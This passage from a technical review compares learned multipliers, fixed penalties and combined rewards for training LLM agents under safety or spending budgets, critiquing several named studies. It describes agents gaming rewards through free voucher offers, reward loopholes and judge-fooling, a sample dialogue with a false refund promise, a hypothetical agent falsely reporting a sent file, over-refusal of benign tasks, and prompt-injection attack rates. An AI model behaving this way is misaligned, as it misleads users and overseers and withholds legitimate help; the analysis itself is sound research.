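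The paper also compares its agents with larger general-purpose models, which gave vouchers far more often. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave them in about 70% of dialogues. This is weak evidence that such models can't keep to a budget, because the prompt printed in the paper includes an instruction to control costs but doesn't mention the 30% limit. A model that sees one conversation at a time also has no information about how many vouchers it has given in the others.

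### How much the multiplier contributed

The researchers retrained the 7B model with parts of the method removed or replaced and tested each version on the hard set. The model trained with the full method gave vouchers in 30.8% of dialogues. The rate was 38.8% with no cost term, 34.5% with a simpler update in place of the PID controller, and 24.6% with λ fixed.

The multiplier therefore accounts for a fall of 8 percentage points, from 38.8% to 30.8%, which is much smaller than the fall from the untrained model's 77.5%. One likely reason is that the turn grades already discourage vouchers. A reply that offers compensation before the facts are clear, or after the agent has issued a voucher, gets the lowest grade on one of the principles. The version without a cost term kept these grades, so its training still discouraged many vouchers.

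The version with a fixed λ was the only one of the four within the limit. Its satisfaction score was 2.52, compared with 2.74 for the full method, and the paper concludes that a fixed penalty is too inflexible. But it reports only one fixed value, which was evidently too high for a 30% target. A somewhat lower value might have given a rate near 30% and a better satisfaction score.

The evidence for PID control is also weak. The difference between 34.5% and 30.8% is 3.7 points, with a standard error of about 4.3 points if the dialogues are independent. The true standard error may be smaller because both versions faced the same customers, but variation between training runs would add to it, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs.

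Satisfaction was lower without the cost term, at 2.60. This is odd because an agent with no cost limit could follow the same policy as one with a limit, so removing the limit can't reduce the best achievable reward. The unconstrained agent may have gained on its turn grades instead, which also count as reward, or its training may have happened to go worse. Either way, the result doesn't fit the paper's explanation that the agent without a cost term raised satisfaction by giving out vouchers.

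Two training runs that differed only in their limit give better evidence that the multiplier works, because the algorithm found a suitable penalty for each. In both, the agent began by giving many vouchers, and the penalty brought the rate down over the first 40 steps. The rate then crept up again. With a limit of 30%, it levelled off at about 28%. With a limit of 20%, it reached the limit at around step 60, λ rose sharply for a second time, and the rate returned to about 20%.

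### Two problems in the update rules

The paper's formula for λ differs from the PID controller of Stooke and colleagues, which it cites. If e is the voucher rate minus 30%, the formula is

λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + K_P eₖ + K_I Σe + K_D(eₖ − eₖ₋₁),

with the result kept between 0 and 5. In Stooke and colleagues' version, the weighted terms make up λ itself. Here they are added to the previous λ, which changes what each one does. Adding K_P eₖ at every step is just the ordinary dual update. The K_D terms add up to a multiple of the latest error, so they do the job of the proportional term. The K_I term sums errors that λ has already summed.

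Summing the errors twice makes λ slower to reverse direction. In the shortcut example, the ordinary update already produced swings that never died down, and the extra sum would make them grow unless K_D was large enough to damp them. The paper's training curves show no such growth, so either the settings prevented it or the code differs from the printed formula.

The other problem comes from combining reward and cost before normalising. Suppose a group of four dialogues has 24 agent turns, one of which issues a voucher, and the other parts of the score have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are unrelated to vouchers. The penalty lowers the voucher turn's advantage by 3.4 at λ = 1 and by 4.7 at λ = 5, the maximum. Raising λ fivefold therefore strengthens the penalty by only about 40%, but it cuts the influence of satisfaction and the turn grades in that group to less than a third. λ doesn't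 cancel out completely, unlike in the case where every episode in the group had the same reward, but a large λ still acts mainly by weakening the reward.

### Promises that cost nothing

In one sample dialogue, a customer complains about a cold crepe. The agent asks for a photo and asks when the customer opened the meal. It offers a small voucher in its fourth reply and, after the customer accepts, issues the voucher in its fifth.

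CMPO applies the penalty only to the fifth reply, although the agent had effectively made the decision in the fourth, when it offered the voucher. The offer therefore gets part of the reward for a satisfied customer but none of the penalty, so training could encourage the agent to offer vouchers and then fail to issue them. A cost critic would assign some of the penalty to the offer. If it predicted a 30% chance of a voucher before the offer and 90% after it, the offer would receive a cost advantage of 0.6 and the fifth reply 0.1.

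In another sample dialogue, the customer demands a refund and refuses to send a photo. The agent eventually says it will start the refund immediately, although its instructions state that it can't process refunds. Under the paper's scoring rules, a reply that promises a refund gets no credit on one item. Yet the automatic judge gave this dialogue full marks for logic, 12 out of 12, and the paper presents it as an example of firm adherence to policy.

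A single dialogue can't show how often this happens. But the false promise harms the company without changing the voucher rate, and the judge didn't detect it. The office agent could behave similarly under a constraint on unauthorised emails, for example by telling a manager that it had sent a file when it hadn't.

### From 30% to 1%

A 30% budget also avoids the shortage of data that makes the office agent's 1% budget difficult. The list of settings gives an update batch of 128 for the controller. If this means 128 dialogues, about 38 of them contain a voucher when the agent is at its limit. With a 1% violation rate, the same batch would contain about one violation. In CMPO's groups of four, the chance that some dialogues have a voucher and others don't is

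1 − 0.7⁴ − 0.3⁴ = 75%,

compared with 4% for an event with a probability of 1%. Most groups therefore show the algorithm what a voucher does to the score, even without a critic.

A test of 240 episodes would also be too small to confirm that an agent was within a 1% budget, because even zero violations would be consistent with a true violation rate of 1.2%.

Gao and colleagues also tested their agents on τ²-bench, in which an agent uses tools to help customers of a shop, an airline and a telephone company. The trained 14B model completed more tasks than the untrained one in all three settings: 47.4% versus 44.7% for the shop, 28.0% versus 16.0% for the airline, and 24.6% versus 17.5% for the telephone company. Training on vouchers evidently didn't damage the model's ability to use tools. But these tests had no budget, so they don't show whether the model would also limit new kinds of spending.

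### A cost critic for a search system

*CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains a cost critic, but the policy it guides doesn't write text. The system answers questions from a knowledge graph, which is a database of linked facts. For example, when the system is asked who co-starred with the actor Brian Backer, one component finds the film *Moving Violations* and adds its link with Backer to a working copy of the graph. A second component follows links from the film to its other actors. A third selects two short facts, which use about 36 of the 512 tokens allowed, and a language model uses them to answer the question.

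The system has three costs: the number of changes to the working graph, the number of steps and the number of tokens passed to the language model. Each has its own budget, critic output and multiplier. The multipliers follow the ordinary dual update, with PID control as an option.

Training changes only the small networks that score possible actions, not the language model. At each step these networks choose from a short list, such as adding a link, following one, going back or stopping, so the critic can forecast the cost of every action on the list. An action's cost advantage is its forecast minus the average forecast for that component's alternatives, with the other two components' actions held fixed. This separates the effect of a choice from luck in the environment's response. The office agent could write far too many different messages for a critic to compare them all this way.

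The critic also has an easier job than one for unauthorised actions, because costs arrive throughout the search and software can count them exactly.

The system correctly answered 87.3% of film questions that require following two links, compared with 78.0% for the best rival. The table shows the results of fixing or removing the multipliers, with time and graph size given relative to the full system.

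| Version | Correct answers | Time | Graph size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned multipliers | 87.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fixed multipliers | 84.6% | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| No multipliers | 85.0% | 1.08 | 1.28 |

The version with learned multipliers searched least and was the most accurate. As with the vouchers, a constraint can't raise the best achievable reward, but it may have helped training find a better policy, since irrelevant facts can mislead the language model. The paper gives one number per version, so the differences in accuracy may be partly due to chance. It also doesn't compare several fixed multiplier values.

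### Budgets that the search system missed

In a separate test, the system did poorly at keeping within its budgets. With a budget of 0.5 for graph changes and 0.7 for steps, it satisfied the constraints in 34.0% of cases, compared with 11.7% for the same kind of training without constraints. The constraints apply only to averages, but the average step cost of 0.738 also seems to have been over budget, if it is on the same scale as the budget.

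The learned multipliers reached only 0.004. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a sign of strong learning because a rival method reached 0.001. But if a correct answer earns a reward of about 1, a multiplier of 0.004 reduces the score of an average search by only 0.003. The dual update should have kept raising the multiplier while the cost was over budget, so the step size was probably too small or training too short. It is also unclear how such a small penalty could have improved on unconstrained training, and some of the gain may come from other differences between the methods.

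The paper also treats each multiplier as a shadow price, but this is valid only once training has settled. A multiplier that is still rising towards its final value would greatly understate the resource's shadow price.

The paper's pseudocode is also inconsistent. One listing subtracts the cost advantages, weighted by the multipliers, before updating the policy. The main training listing computes the advantage from the task output alone. If the code followed the main listing, the multipliers would have no effect on the policy. The main text describes the first version, so the main training listing may be an error in the write-up.

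An operator can also run the finished system with hard limits. The software then ends the search when the steps run out and removes text that exceeds the token limit, which keeps each search close to its limits regardless of what the policy has learned.

### Multipliers chosen by hand

*Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes its method in terms of Lagrange multipliers but never updates them. The controller is a language model that manages three other models of different sizes. It sends a mathematics problem to one of them, reads the answer and writes a critique. It then accepts the answer or passes the problem to a stronger model. Training allows at most three turns. The constraint allows the strongest model to take up to 25% of all calls and the middle one up to 50%.

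The researchers set the multipliers to 0.25 for the strongest model, 0.125 for the middle one and 0 for the weakest. The method therefore uses a fixed penalty, and it has no cost critic.

The penalties still had a clear effect. Choosing a model that solves the problem earns the controller 0.5, so the expected reward for choosing model k is

0.5pₖ − ξₖ,

where pₖ is the model's chance of being right and ξₖ is its multiplier. On the benchmark used for training, the three models in one of the tested systems answer 95.6%, 75.7% and 55.4% of problems correctly. Without penalties, the strongest model is the best choice for an average problem, with an expected reward of 0.48 compared with 0.28 for the weakest. With the penalties, the strongest model's value drops to 0.23 and the weakest becomes the best choice. The strongest is then worth using only when it raises the chance of a correct answer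 by more than 50 percentage points over the weakest.

In the tests, the controller trained without penalties sent every problem to the strongest model. It averaged 56.5% accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 80.5% for the controller trained with penalties. The strongest model on its own would have scored 85.9%.

Without penalties, the controller scored low because the test software redirected problems to the next-best model once the strongest model had used up its quota. The strongest model therefore received problems regardless of their difficulty, and the result was almost the same as choosing models at random, which scored 56.1%. The penalties taught the controller to save the strongest model for problems that needed it. However, the software enforced the 25% limit for every method, so the reported compliance isn't evidence that the controller learned to stay within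 the limit.

The reward gives the controller a separate reason to try weak models first. If only the strongest model can solve a problem, sending it there directly earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and recognising that the answer is correct earns another 0.5, for a total of 0.75. If the controller tries the weakest model first, it earns nothing for that choice, then 0.5 for recognising the wrong answer, 0.25 for choosing the strongest model and 0.5 for accepting its answer, for a total of 1.25. Each extra turn is another chance to earn reward, which may partly explain the controller's restraint in using strong models.

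Learning these multipliers would have required a different cost. The paper's derivation replaces the number of calls actually made with the maximum number of turns, which loosens the limit. With a maximum of three turns, it would allow 0.75 calls to the strongest model per problem. If problems averaged 1.3 calls, that would be 58% of all calls, well above the 25% limit. An exact version would assign a cost of 0.75 to each call to the strongest model and −0.25 to every other call, with a budget of zero. An ordinary dual update could then enforce the limit.

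Fang and colleagues also avoid a critic by branching. They sample four outputs from the starting state, four more from each resulting state, and so on, then average the results to estimate the value of a choice. This takes up to 84 outputs per problem over three turns (4 + 16 + 64). The last turn alone would need about a trillion outputs if the method were applied to the office agent's 20 turns.

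The controller's critiques are also a small test of using a language model as a judge. On its training benchmark, the controller caught 77% of wrong answers and rejected 7% of correct ones. The benchmark used mathematics problems with known answers, so training could reward every correct verdict. Few developers could supply as many reliable labels for whether an email was authorised.

### How the experiments compare

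Safe RLHF combined a policy that writes text, a cost critic, a learned multiplier and a cost based on harm, but its episodes were single replies. Each multi-turn experiment lacks at least one of these four parts. CMPO has a policy that writes text and a learned multiplier, and CLAUSE has a cost critic and learned multipliers. AgentDoG trained agents to avoid unsafe behaviour, but with fixed weights in a combined reward. A developer of the office agent would have to combine the four parts without evidence from these experiments that they work together over multiple turns.

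| Study | Policy's output | What the cost measures | Episode length | Cost critic | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues (Safe RLHF) | Text | Harmful content | One reply | Yes | Learned | Harmful replies fell from 53.08% to 2.45% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | Text and tool calls | Unsafe behaviour | Several turns | No | None; fixed weights | Harm score fell from 57.5% to 28.5% with reinforcement learning alone |
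| Gao and colleagues (CMPO) | Text and a voucher decision | Vouchers | Up to 10 or 15 rounds | No | Learned, with PID control | 30.8% and 34.6% for 7B, 27.5% and 28.7% for 14B; limit 30% |
| Zhao and colleagues (CLAUSE) | Choices from a short list | Graph changes, steps and tokens | Up to the step budget | Yes, with three cost outputs | Three, learned | Constraints satisfied in 34.0% of cases |
| Fang and colleagues (routing controller) | Text and a choice of model | Calls to stronger models | Up to 3 turns in training | No | Set by hand | Accuracy of 80.5% with penalties and 56.5% without; software enforced the limit |

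## When is a constraint better than a fixed penalty or a combined reward?

Suppose the developer of the office agent knew before training that λ would settle at 1.2. They could subtract 1.2 from the reward for every violation and leave out the dual update. The two objectives would be

J_R − 1.2(J_C − 0.01)  and  J_R − 1.2J_C.

The two objectives differ by 0.012 whatever the agent does, so the same policies maximise both. A learned multiplier is therefore useful mainly for finding the right weight, and a developer who already knows that weight gains little from it.

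Even the right weight doesn't always identify the right policy. In the shortcut example, every violation rate scored the same at λ = 0.2. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' two-region task had a similar problem, and ordinary dual updates also fail on it.

### Why the right weight is hard to know

The right penalty weight depends on what the agent can do, which changes during training. Suppose every task requires one email, and the agent knows only the probability q that sending it is unauthorised. Across tasks, q is spread evenly between 0% and 20%. Sending completes the task and earns 1, while holding back earns 0. With a penalty of λ for each unauthorised email, sending is worth 1 − λq on average, so the best policy sends whenever q is below 1/λ. To keep unauthorised emails within a budget of 1% of tasks, the cutoff has to be 6.3%, which corresponds to λ = 15.8. The agent then completes 32%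 of its tasks.

Now the agent gets better at checking permissions, and q falls to between 0% and 10%. With λ fixed at 15.8, the cutoff stays at 6.3%. The agent completes 63% of its tasks, but its violation rate doubles to 2% because it sends many more emails. A dual update would raise λ to 22.4. The agent would then complete 45% of its tasks, and its violation rate would return to 1%.

Which result is better depends on what the developer knows. If one violation does as much harm as 15.8 completed tasks do good, the fixed penalty is better because it lets the agent complete more tasks. If the company has promised its clients a 1% limit on violations, the constraint is better. The best argument for a constraint is that people can often name a tolerable rate of leaks more easily than they can say how many completed tasks would make up for one leak.

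In simulated control experiments, too, the right penalty weight varied by task. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), agents that earned high rewards needed larger penalties to meet their limits, and the same penalties often gave very poor results on tasks with lower rewards. The paper also notes that reward grows during training, so a penalty large enough for the end of training may dominate at the start, and the agent could learn to avoid violations without ever learning the task.

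*Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes* (2019) found that each pairing of a simulated robot task and a rule had its own best penalty, and that reward fell smoothly on either side of it. A developer using a fixed penalty therefore has to repeat the search for every new task and rule, which favors a constraint, though a penalty close to the best one loses little reward.

*Constraints as Rewards* (2025), a paper on robot learning, says that there is no systematic procedure for choosing the weights in a combined reward, and it replaces them with constraints. *Position* (2025) recommends constraints throughout deep learning, arguing that a fixed penalty solves a substitute problem instead of the one the developer cares about. Someone still has to choose the limits, but the meaning of a limit such as "one episode in a hundred" is clear before training starts.

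### What a constraint costs

A fixed penalty has one number to tune, while a learned multiplier has a step size or three PID weights, a cap, and often a moving average. PPO-Lagrangian also needs a cost critic.

The constraint also depends on an accurate measurement of the violation rate, because the algorithm adjusts λ by comparing the average cost label with a target. A judge's false alarms can therefore push λ up. A fixed penalty uses the same faulty labels, but they don't change its weight.

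A budget can also work as a target. If the office agent's violation rate is 0.3%, the dual update lowers λ until the rate reaches the 1% budget or the agent has nothing more to gain from violations. A fixed penalty keeps pushing the rate down. A developer who would prefer no violations may not want an algorithm that weakens the penalty whenever the agent is under budget.

Neither a constraint nor a fixed penalty rules out a violation in a particular episode, and a constraint doesn't ensure that the agent stays within its cost budget during training. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) mentions a four-legged robot that kept breaking its constraint while exploring, possibly because of the lag in adjusting the penalty. Such violations are harmless in a sandbox but would matter if the agent were trained on real mailboxes.

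### Multiplying task success by safety

Several recent studies train agents to be safe without a budget or a multiplier. The simplest approach is to multiply a task score by a safety score. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, define success this way for SCOPE, an agent that operates a desktop computer from screenshots:

R = (task score) × Πₜ 1[no hazard triggered at step t].

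The hazards include fake login pages, deceptive pop-ups and instructions planted in documents. Software checks after every step whether the agent has triggered one, because the agent could undo the visible result before the episode ends.

If the task score r and the cost c are both 0 or 1, multiplying r by 1 − c gives a combined reward of r − rc. This penalizes a violation by 1, but only when the agent completes the task. An office agent that can't finish a task honestly therefore loses nothing by trying a forbidden shortcut. If the shortcut always works and the detector misses one violation in ten, trying it gives an average reward of 0.1. With a separate penalty of λ for each detected violation, the average would be 1 − 0.9λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.11.

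SCOPE's experiments don't test the product as a training reward, because the reinforcement learning used 961 ordinary tasks and rewarded only completion. The safe behaviour came from an earlier stage, in which the model imitated 2,199 ordinary episodes, 460 in which an agent avoided a hazard and finished the task, and 81 refusals. That stage raised the attack-avoidance rate on the OS-BLIND benchmark from 5.0% to 66.3%, but only to 13.0% without the refusals. Reinforcement learning then raised success on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, from 49.7% to 54.2%, while attack avoidance fell to 64.3%.

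So a limited amount of training for task success didn't erase the safe behaviour the agent had learned from examples. Longer training might, since the reward gave the agent no incentive to keep it. Kang and colleagues also point out that the avoidance rate includes episodes in which the agent simply failed.

Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, also use a product, but the safety part depends on the type of task:

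R = (format score) × (score for this type of task).

Both scores are 0 or 1. On a benign request, the agent earns 1 by making a valid tool call without asking for confirmation. On a malicious request, it has to refuse and call no tools. On a sensitive request, such as deleting files, it has to ask the user first. The sandbox answers yes or no at random, and the agent earns 1 only if it follows the answer. If a tool returns a malicious instruction, the agent has to warn the user and wait for a decision.

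Each type of task has one correct behaviour, so the reward contains no explicit weight between safety and usefulness. In effect, the mix of tasks sets the balance, since including more malicious requests trains the model more on refusing.

The score of a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 5.6 to 99.2 on the researchers' own malicious requests, but only from 31.9 to 43.5 on the public Agent-SafetyBench, where a prompt-based defence reached 91.5 without training. The model's accuracy on BFCL, a test of ordinary tool use, fell from 95.5% to 67.3%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that general performance does not degrade significantly. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell less, from 95.3% to 91.3%.

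Training the 14B model on user requests alone raised the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 12.4% to 51.4%. Training on both kinds of threat reduced the rate to 3.0%. A constraint would have the same weakness if its cost labels covered only one kind of threat.

### Averaging separate scores

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, score four aspects of each episode: the choice of tools, the inputs to those tools, the final response, and helpfulness. A language model writes a checklist for each task in advance. Programs then check every item except whether the agent refused, which a small safety model decides. Each aspect gets a score rᵢ between −1 and 1, and the reward is

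R = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

The weights are fixed for each type of task. Helpfulness has a weight of 0 on harmful requests and 3 out of a total of 4.5 on benign ones. On sensitive requests, the weights are 2.5 for tools, 2 for inputs, 1.5 for the response and 2.5 for helpfulness.

Suppose an agent handles a sensitive request with a completely unsafe choice of tools but scores perfectly on everything else. Its reward is (−2.5 + 2 + 1.5 + 2.5)/8.5 = 0.41, the same as for an agent that is completely safe and completely unhelpful. Some checklist items are non-negotiable and carry an extra penalty, which could separate the two cases. For the office agent, a penalty of λ = 1 also gives unsafe success and safe failure the same reward. AgentDoG's combined reward was higher for the unsafe success.

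An episode also loses 0.6 if it finishes with empty reasoning, because agents might otherwise learn to omit their reasoning. An episode that runs out of tokens scores −0.5, whatever happened in it. An agent that would otherwise score −1 therefore does better by running out of tokens, although on most tasks it could score higher still by refusing or behaving safely.

Loye and colleagues trained on 2,353 tasks (2,000 harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign) with at most four turns each. The table gives the average risk score over four safety benchmarks and the accuracy on BFCL. The "Rule" reward is adapted from Sha and colleagues, and the "guard model" reward comes from a safety classifier that returns a single verdict.

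| Model | Measure | Untrained | Rule | Guard model | RUBAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Risk | 52.7% | 24.2% | 26.0% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Tool use | 83.7% | 80.8% | 79.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Risk | 54.8% | 26.4% | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Tool use | 85.3% | 81.2% | 82.3% | 82.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Risk | 37.1% | 24.6% | 20.7% | 28.2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Tool use | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.0% |

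RUBAS was clearly better on the smallest model and only slightly better on the 14B one. In all three training runs on GLM-4.7-Flash, both simpler rewards produced an agent that couldn't call tools. Their low risk scores aren't evidence of safety, because these agents had no way to misuse tools. Constrained training could have the same problem, since a broken agent would easily satisfy the constraint.

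The four scores partly conflict. Removing the score for tool inputs raised safety by 6.2 points but lowered tool-use accuracy by 3.8. Letting a language model choose new weights for each task did no better than using fixed ones. This suggests hand-set weights can be good enough when the aim is general improvement and nobody has promised a particular rate.

### Ranking whole episodes

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, avoid absolute scores for safety. In their method, MOSAIC, the agent plans, optionally writes a safety check, and then either acts or calls a refusal tool that ends the episode. For each task it produces four episodes, and GPT-4o compares them in pairs. An episode gets 1 for each win and 0.5 for each tie, so its total is between 0 and 3. The full reward is

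R = (total from comparisons) + (format score, 0 to 2) − (length penalty).

The length penalty is zero for turns of up to 400 tokens and rises steadily after that.

Comparisons can separate episodes that a 0-or-1 label treats as equal. An agent that refuses a planted instruction immediately and one that follows it for three turns before stopping may both finish without a leak, but the judge can rank the first higher. This would help with the 92% of groups in which the office agent commits no violation, so a binary cost gives no signal.

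The comparisons can't measure how often violations happen. Four episodes always share six points, so their average score is 1.5 whether all of them leak a file or none does. A dual update would therefore need a separate cost label. The judge also reads the agent's reasoning, so training puts pressure on that reasoning.

In one training example, a user asks for a summary of research on sound therapy. The judge gave 2.5 points to an episode that found and read a relevant file, 2 points to one that refused, and 1 and 0.5 points to two that answered from memory. This ranking somewhat encouraged refusal, even though the request looks harmless and the judge was instructed that agents should not refuse benign tasks.

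The effects differed between models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the harm score on AgentHarm fell from 0.18 to 0.09 and refusals of harmful tasks rose from 74% to 87%, but completion of benign tasks on Agent Security Bench fell from 90% to 84%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's completion of those benign tasks rose from 44% to 85%. Phi-4's refusals of benign AgentHarm tasks fell from 43% to 19%, but the success rate of direct attacks on it rose from 19% to 28%. The paper presents these changes as correcting each model's main fault. For a developer with a limit on successful attacks, however, Phi-4 got worse, and this reward has no mechanism to prevent that.

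When the judge scored each episode on its own rather than by comparison, Qwen2.5-7B refused 79% of harmful tasks instead of 87%, and direct attacks succeeded 51% of the time instead of 42%. But the model completed more benign tasks, 89% compared with 84%. Comparisons may therefore have helped partly by making the model more cautious, which a larger safety weight could also have done.

### The case against training on a hard budget

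Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, argue that some budgets don't belong in training at all. Their agents pay for each tool call and have a strict spending limit B for each task. The ideal reward is again a product:

R = (answer quality) × 1[total spending ≤ B].

They call it impractical to train on this reward directly. The agent can write any text as a tool's input, which makes exploration and credit assignment very demanding, and practising with real tools costs money. Tools and prices also change from one task to the next, so what the agent learned may be out of date by the time someone uses the agent.

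INTENT is an alternative that leaves the agent's weights unchanged. Before each tool call, a smaller model simulates the rest of the agent's plan, assuming every call succeeds. INTENT then divides each tool's price by its predicted chance of success to allow for retries. If a plan uses a tool priced at 10 with a 50% chance of success and another priced at 8 with an 80% chance, the estimate is 10/0.5 + 8/0.8 = 30. If the agent has only 25 left to spend, INTENT blocks the call and shows the agent the simulated plan so that it can find a cheaper one. A risk setting makes the check stricter or looser.

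The tests used 765 tasks with a budget of 50 and random tool prices between 5 and 50. When GPT-4.1 mini only had the prices and its spending in the prompt, it stayed within budget on 67.2% of tasks and solved 30.9%. With INTENT, it always stayed within budget and solved 63.8%. Blocking calls that the agent can't afford also guarantees that it stays within budget, and the three rival methods that did this solved between 44.9% and 53.0%. INTENT's advantage over them is its higher success rate, but it used 1.7 times the tokens of an agent with no cost information.

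The objection to training is only partly convincing. Exploration and credit assignment are hard for any agent, yet Lamb and colleagues trained agents that adapted to new budgets for tokens and tool calls. The point about changing tools is stronger, because a prompt can list a new tool's price but not its reliability. Liu and colleagues didn't train an agent on the budget, so their results don't show whether training would help. Their method also needs the price of each call in advance, and the office agent has no price list for unauthorised actions.

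### A fair comparison

None of these five studies tests its method against a learned multiplier.

| Study | Where safety or spending enters | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Pairwise comparisons in the reward | Untrained models, separate scores, no safety checks |
| Loye and colleagues | Weighted average in the reward | Rule, guard model, preference pairs, imitation |
| Sha and colleagues | 0-or-1 reward for each type of task | No defence, prompt-based defence |
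| Kang and colleagues | Examples before reinforcement learning | Other agents, other mixtures of examples |
| Liu and colleagues | Checks while the agent runs | Prompts, other planners |

A fair test would give every method the same starting model, training tasks and cost labels. It would measure final violation rates with a separate set of checked labels, in case one of the models had learned to fool the training judge. With GRPO, all methods should also normalise reward and cost in the same way, since a fixed weight of just 0.01 suppressed nearly all violations in one of Constrained GRPO's setups.

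Each method should get the same number of training runs for tuning. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020), which used simulated driving, tried 50 random settings for each of its penalty-based baselines and still had trouble finding good ones. CMPO was compared with only one fixed λ, which is far less tuning. For the learned multiplier, runs spent choosing the step size and the cap also count as tuning.

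Methods should be compared on task success at equal violation rates. If one agent completes 70% of tasks with a 2% violation rate and another completes 64% with a 1% rate, neither is clearly better. Training each method at several weights or budgets gives a curve of success against violation rate, and the developer can then compare the two methods' success at a 1% rate. Telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate with reasonable confidence takes about 2,300 test episodes per agent, or 23 million tokens for the office agent. Each setting also needs several training runs, because chance differences between runs can be larger than the difference between methods.

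Spoor and colleagues' tests suggest that, with enough runs, a search over fixed weights should come close to anything a multiplier can find. It would be more useful to compare how well each method does after one run, three runs or ten. The experimenters could then change the mix of tasks and train again with the same settings. If the multiplier saves the developer from guessing, its result should stay near 1% while the fixed penalty's result drifts.

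### Choosing an approach

A learned multiplier is more reasonable when the developer has a specific target rate, can measure it easily and expects to retrain as models and tasks change. Limits on vouchers and tokens meet these conditions. A 1% limit on unauthorised actions meets them poorly, because each batch contains only about five violations and a judge may add more false alarms than that.

A fixed penalty makes more sense when the developer can say how much reward a violation should subtract, or when a violation should always be worse than failing the task. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the labels are accurate, λ = 2 means a deliberate violation always loses more reward than it can gain. The reward lost by avoiding violations can also be small, as in the shortcut example. A budget of zero also favours a fixed penalty, because a dual update could only raise λ.

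A very large penalty does more harm when the agent is unsure what it may do. In the email example, the agent would complete 5% of its tasks with λ = 100. Learning the penalty weight λ is worth the effort if permissions are often unclear and the violation rate can be measured.

Combined rewards suit qualities that are hard to count, such as whether an agent refused early enough or asked a sensible question first. They also give a signal when violations are too rare to learn from. The developer still has to measure the violation rate separately, and should expect to adjust the weights by hand if the rate is too high. If a single occurrence is unacceptable and a program can recognise the action, the tool should block it, whichever reward the agent trains on.
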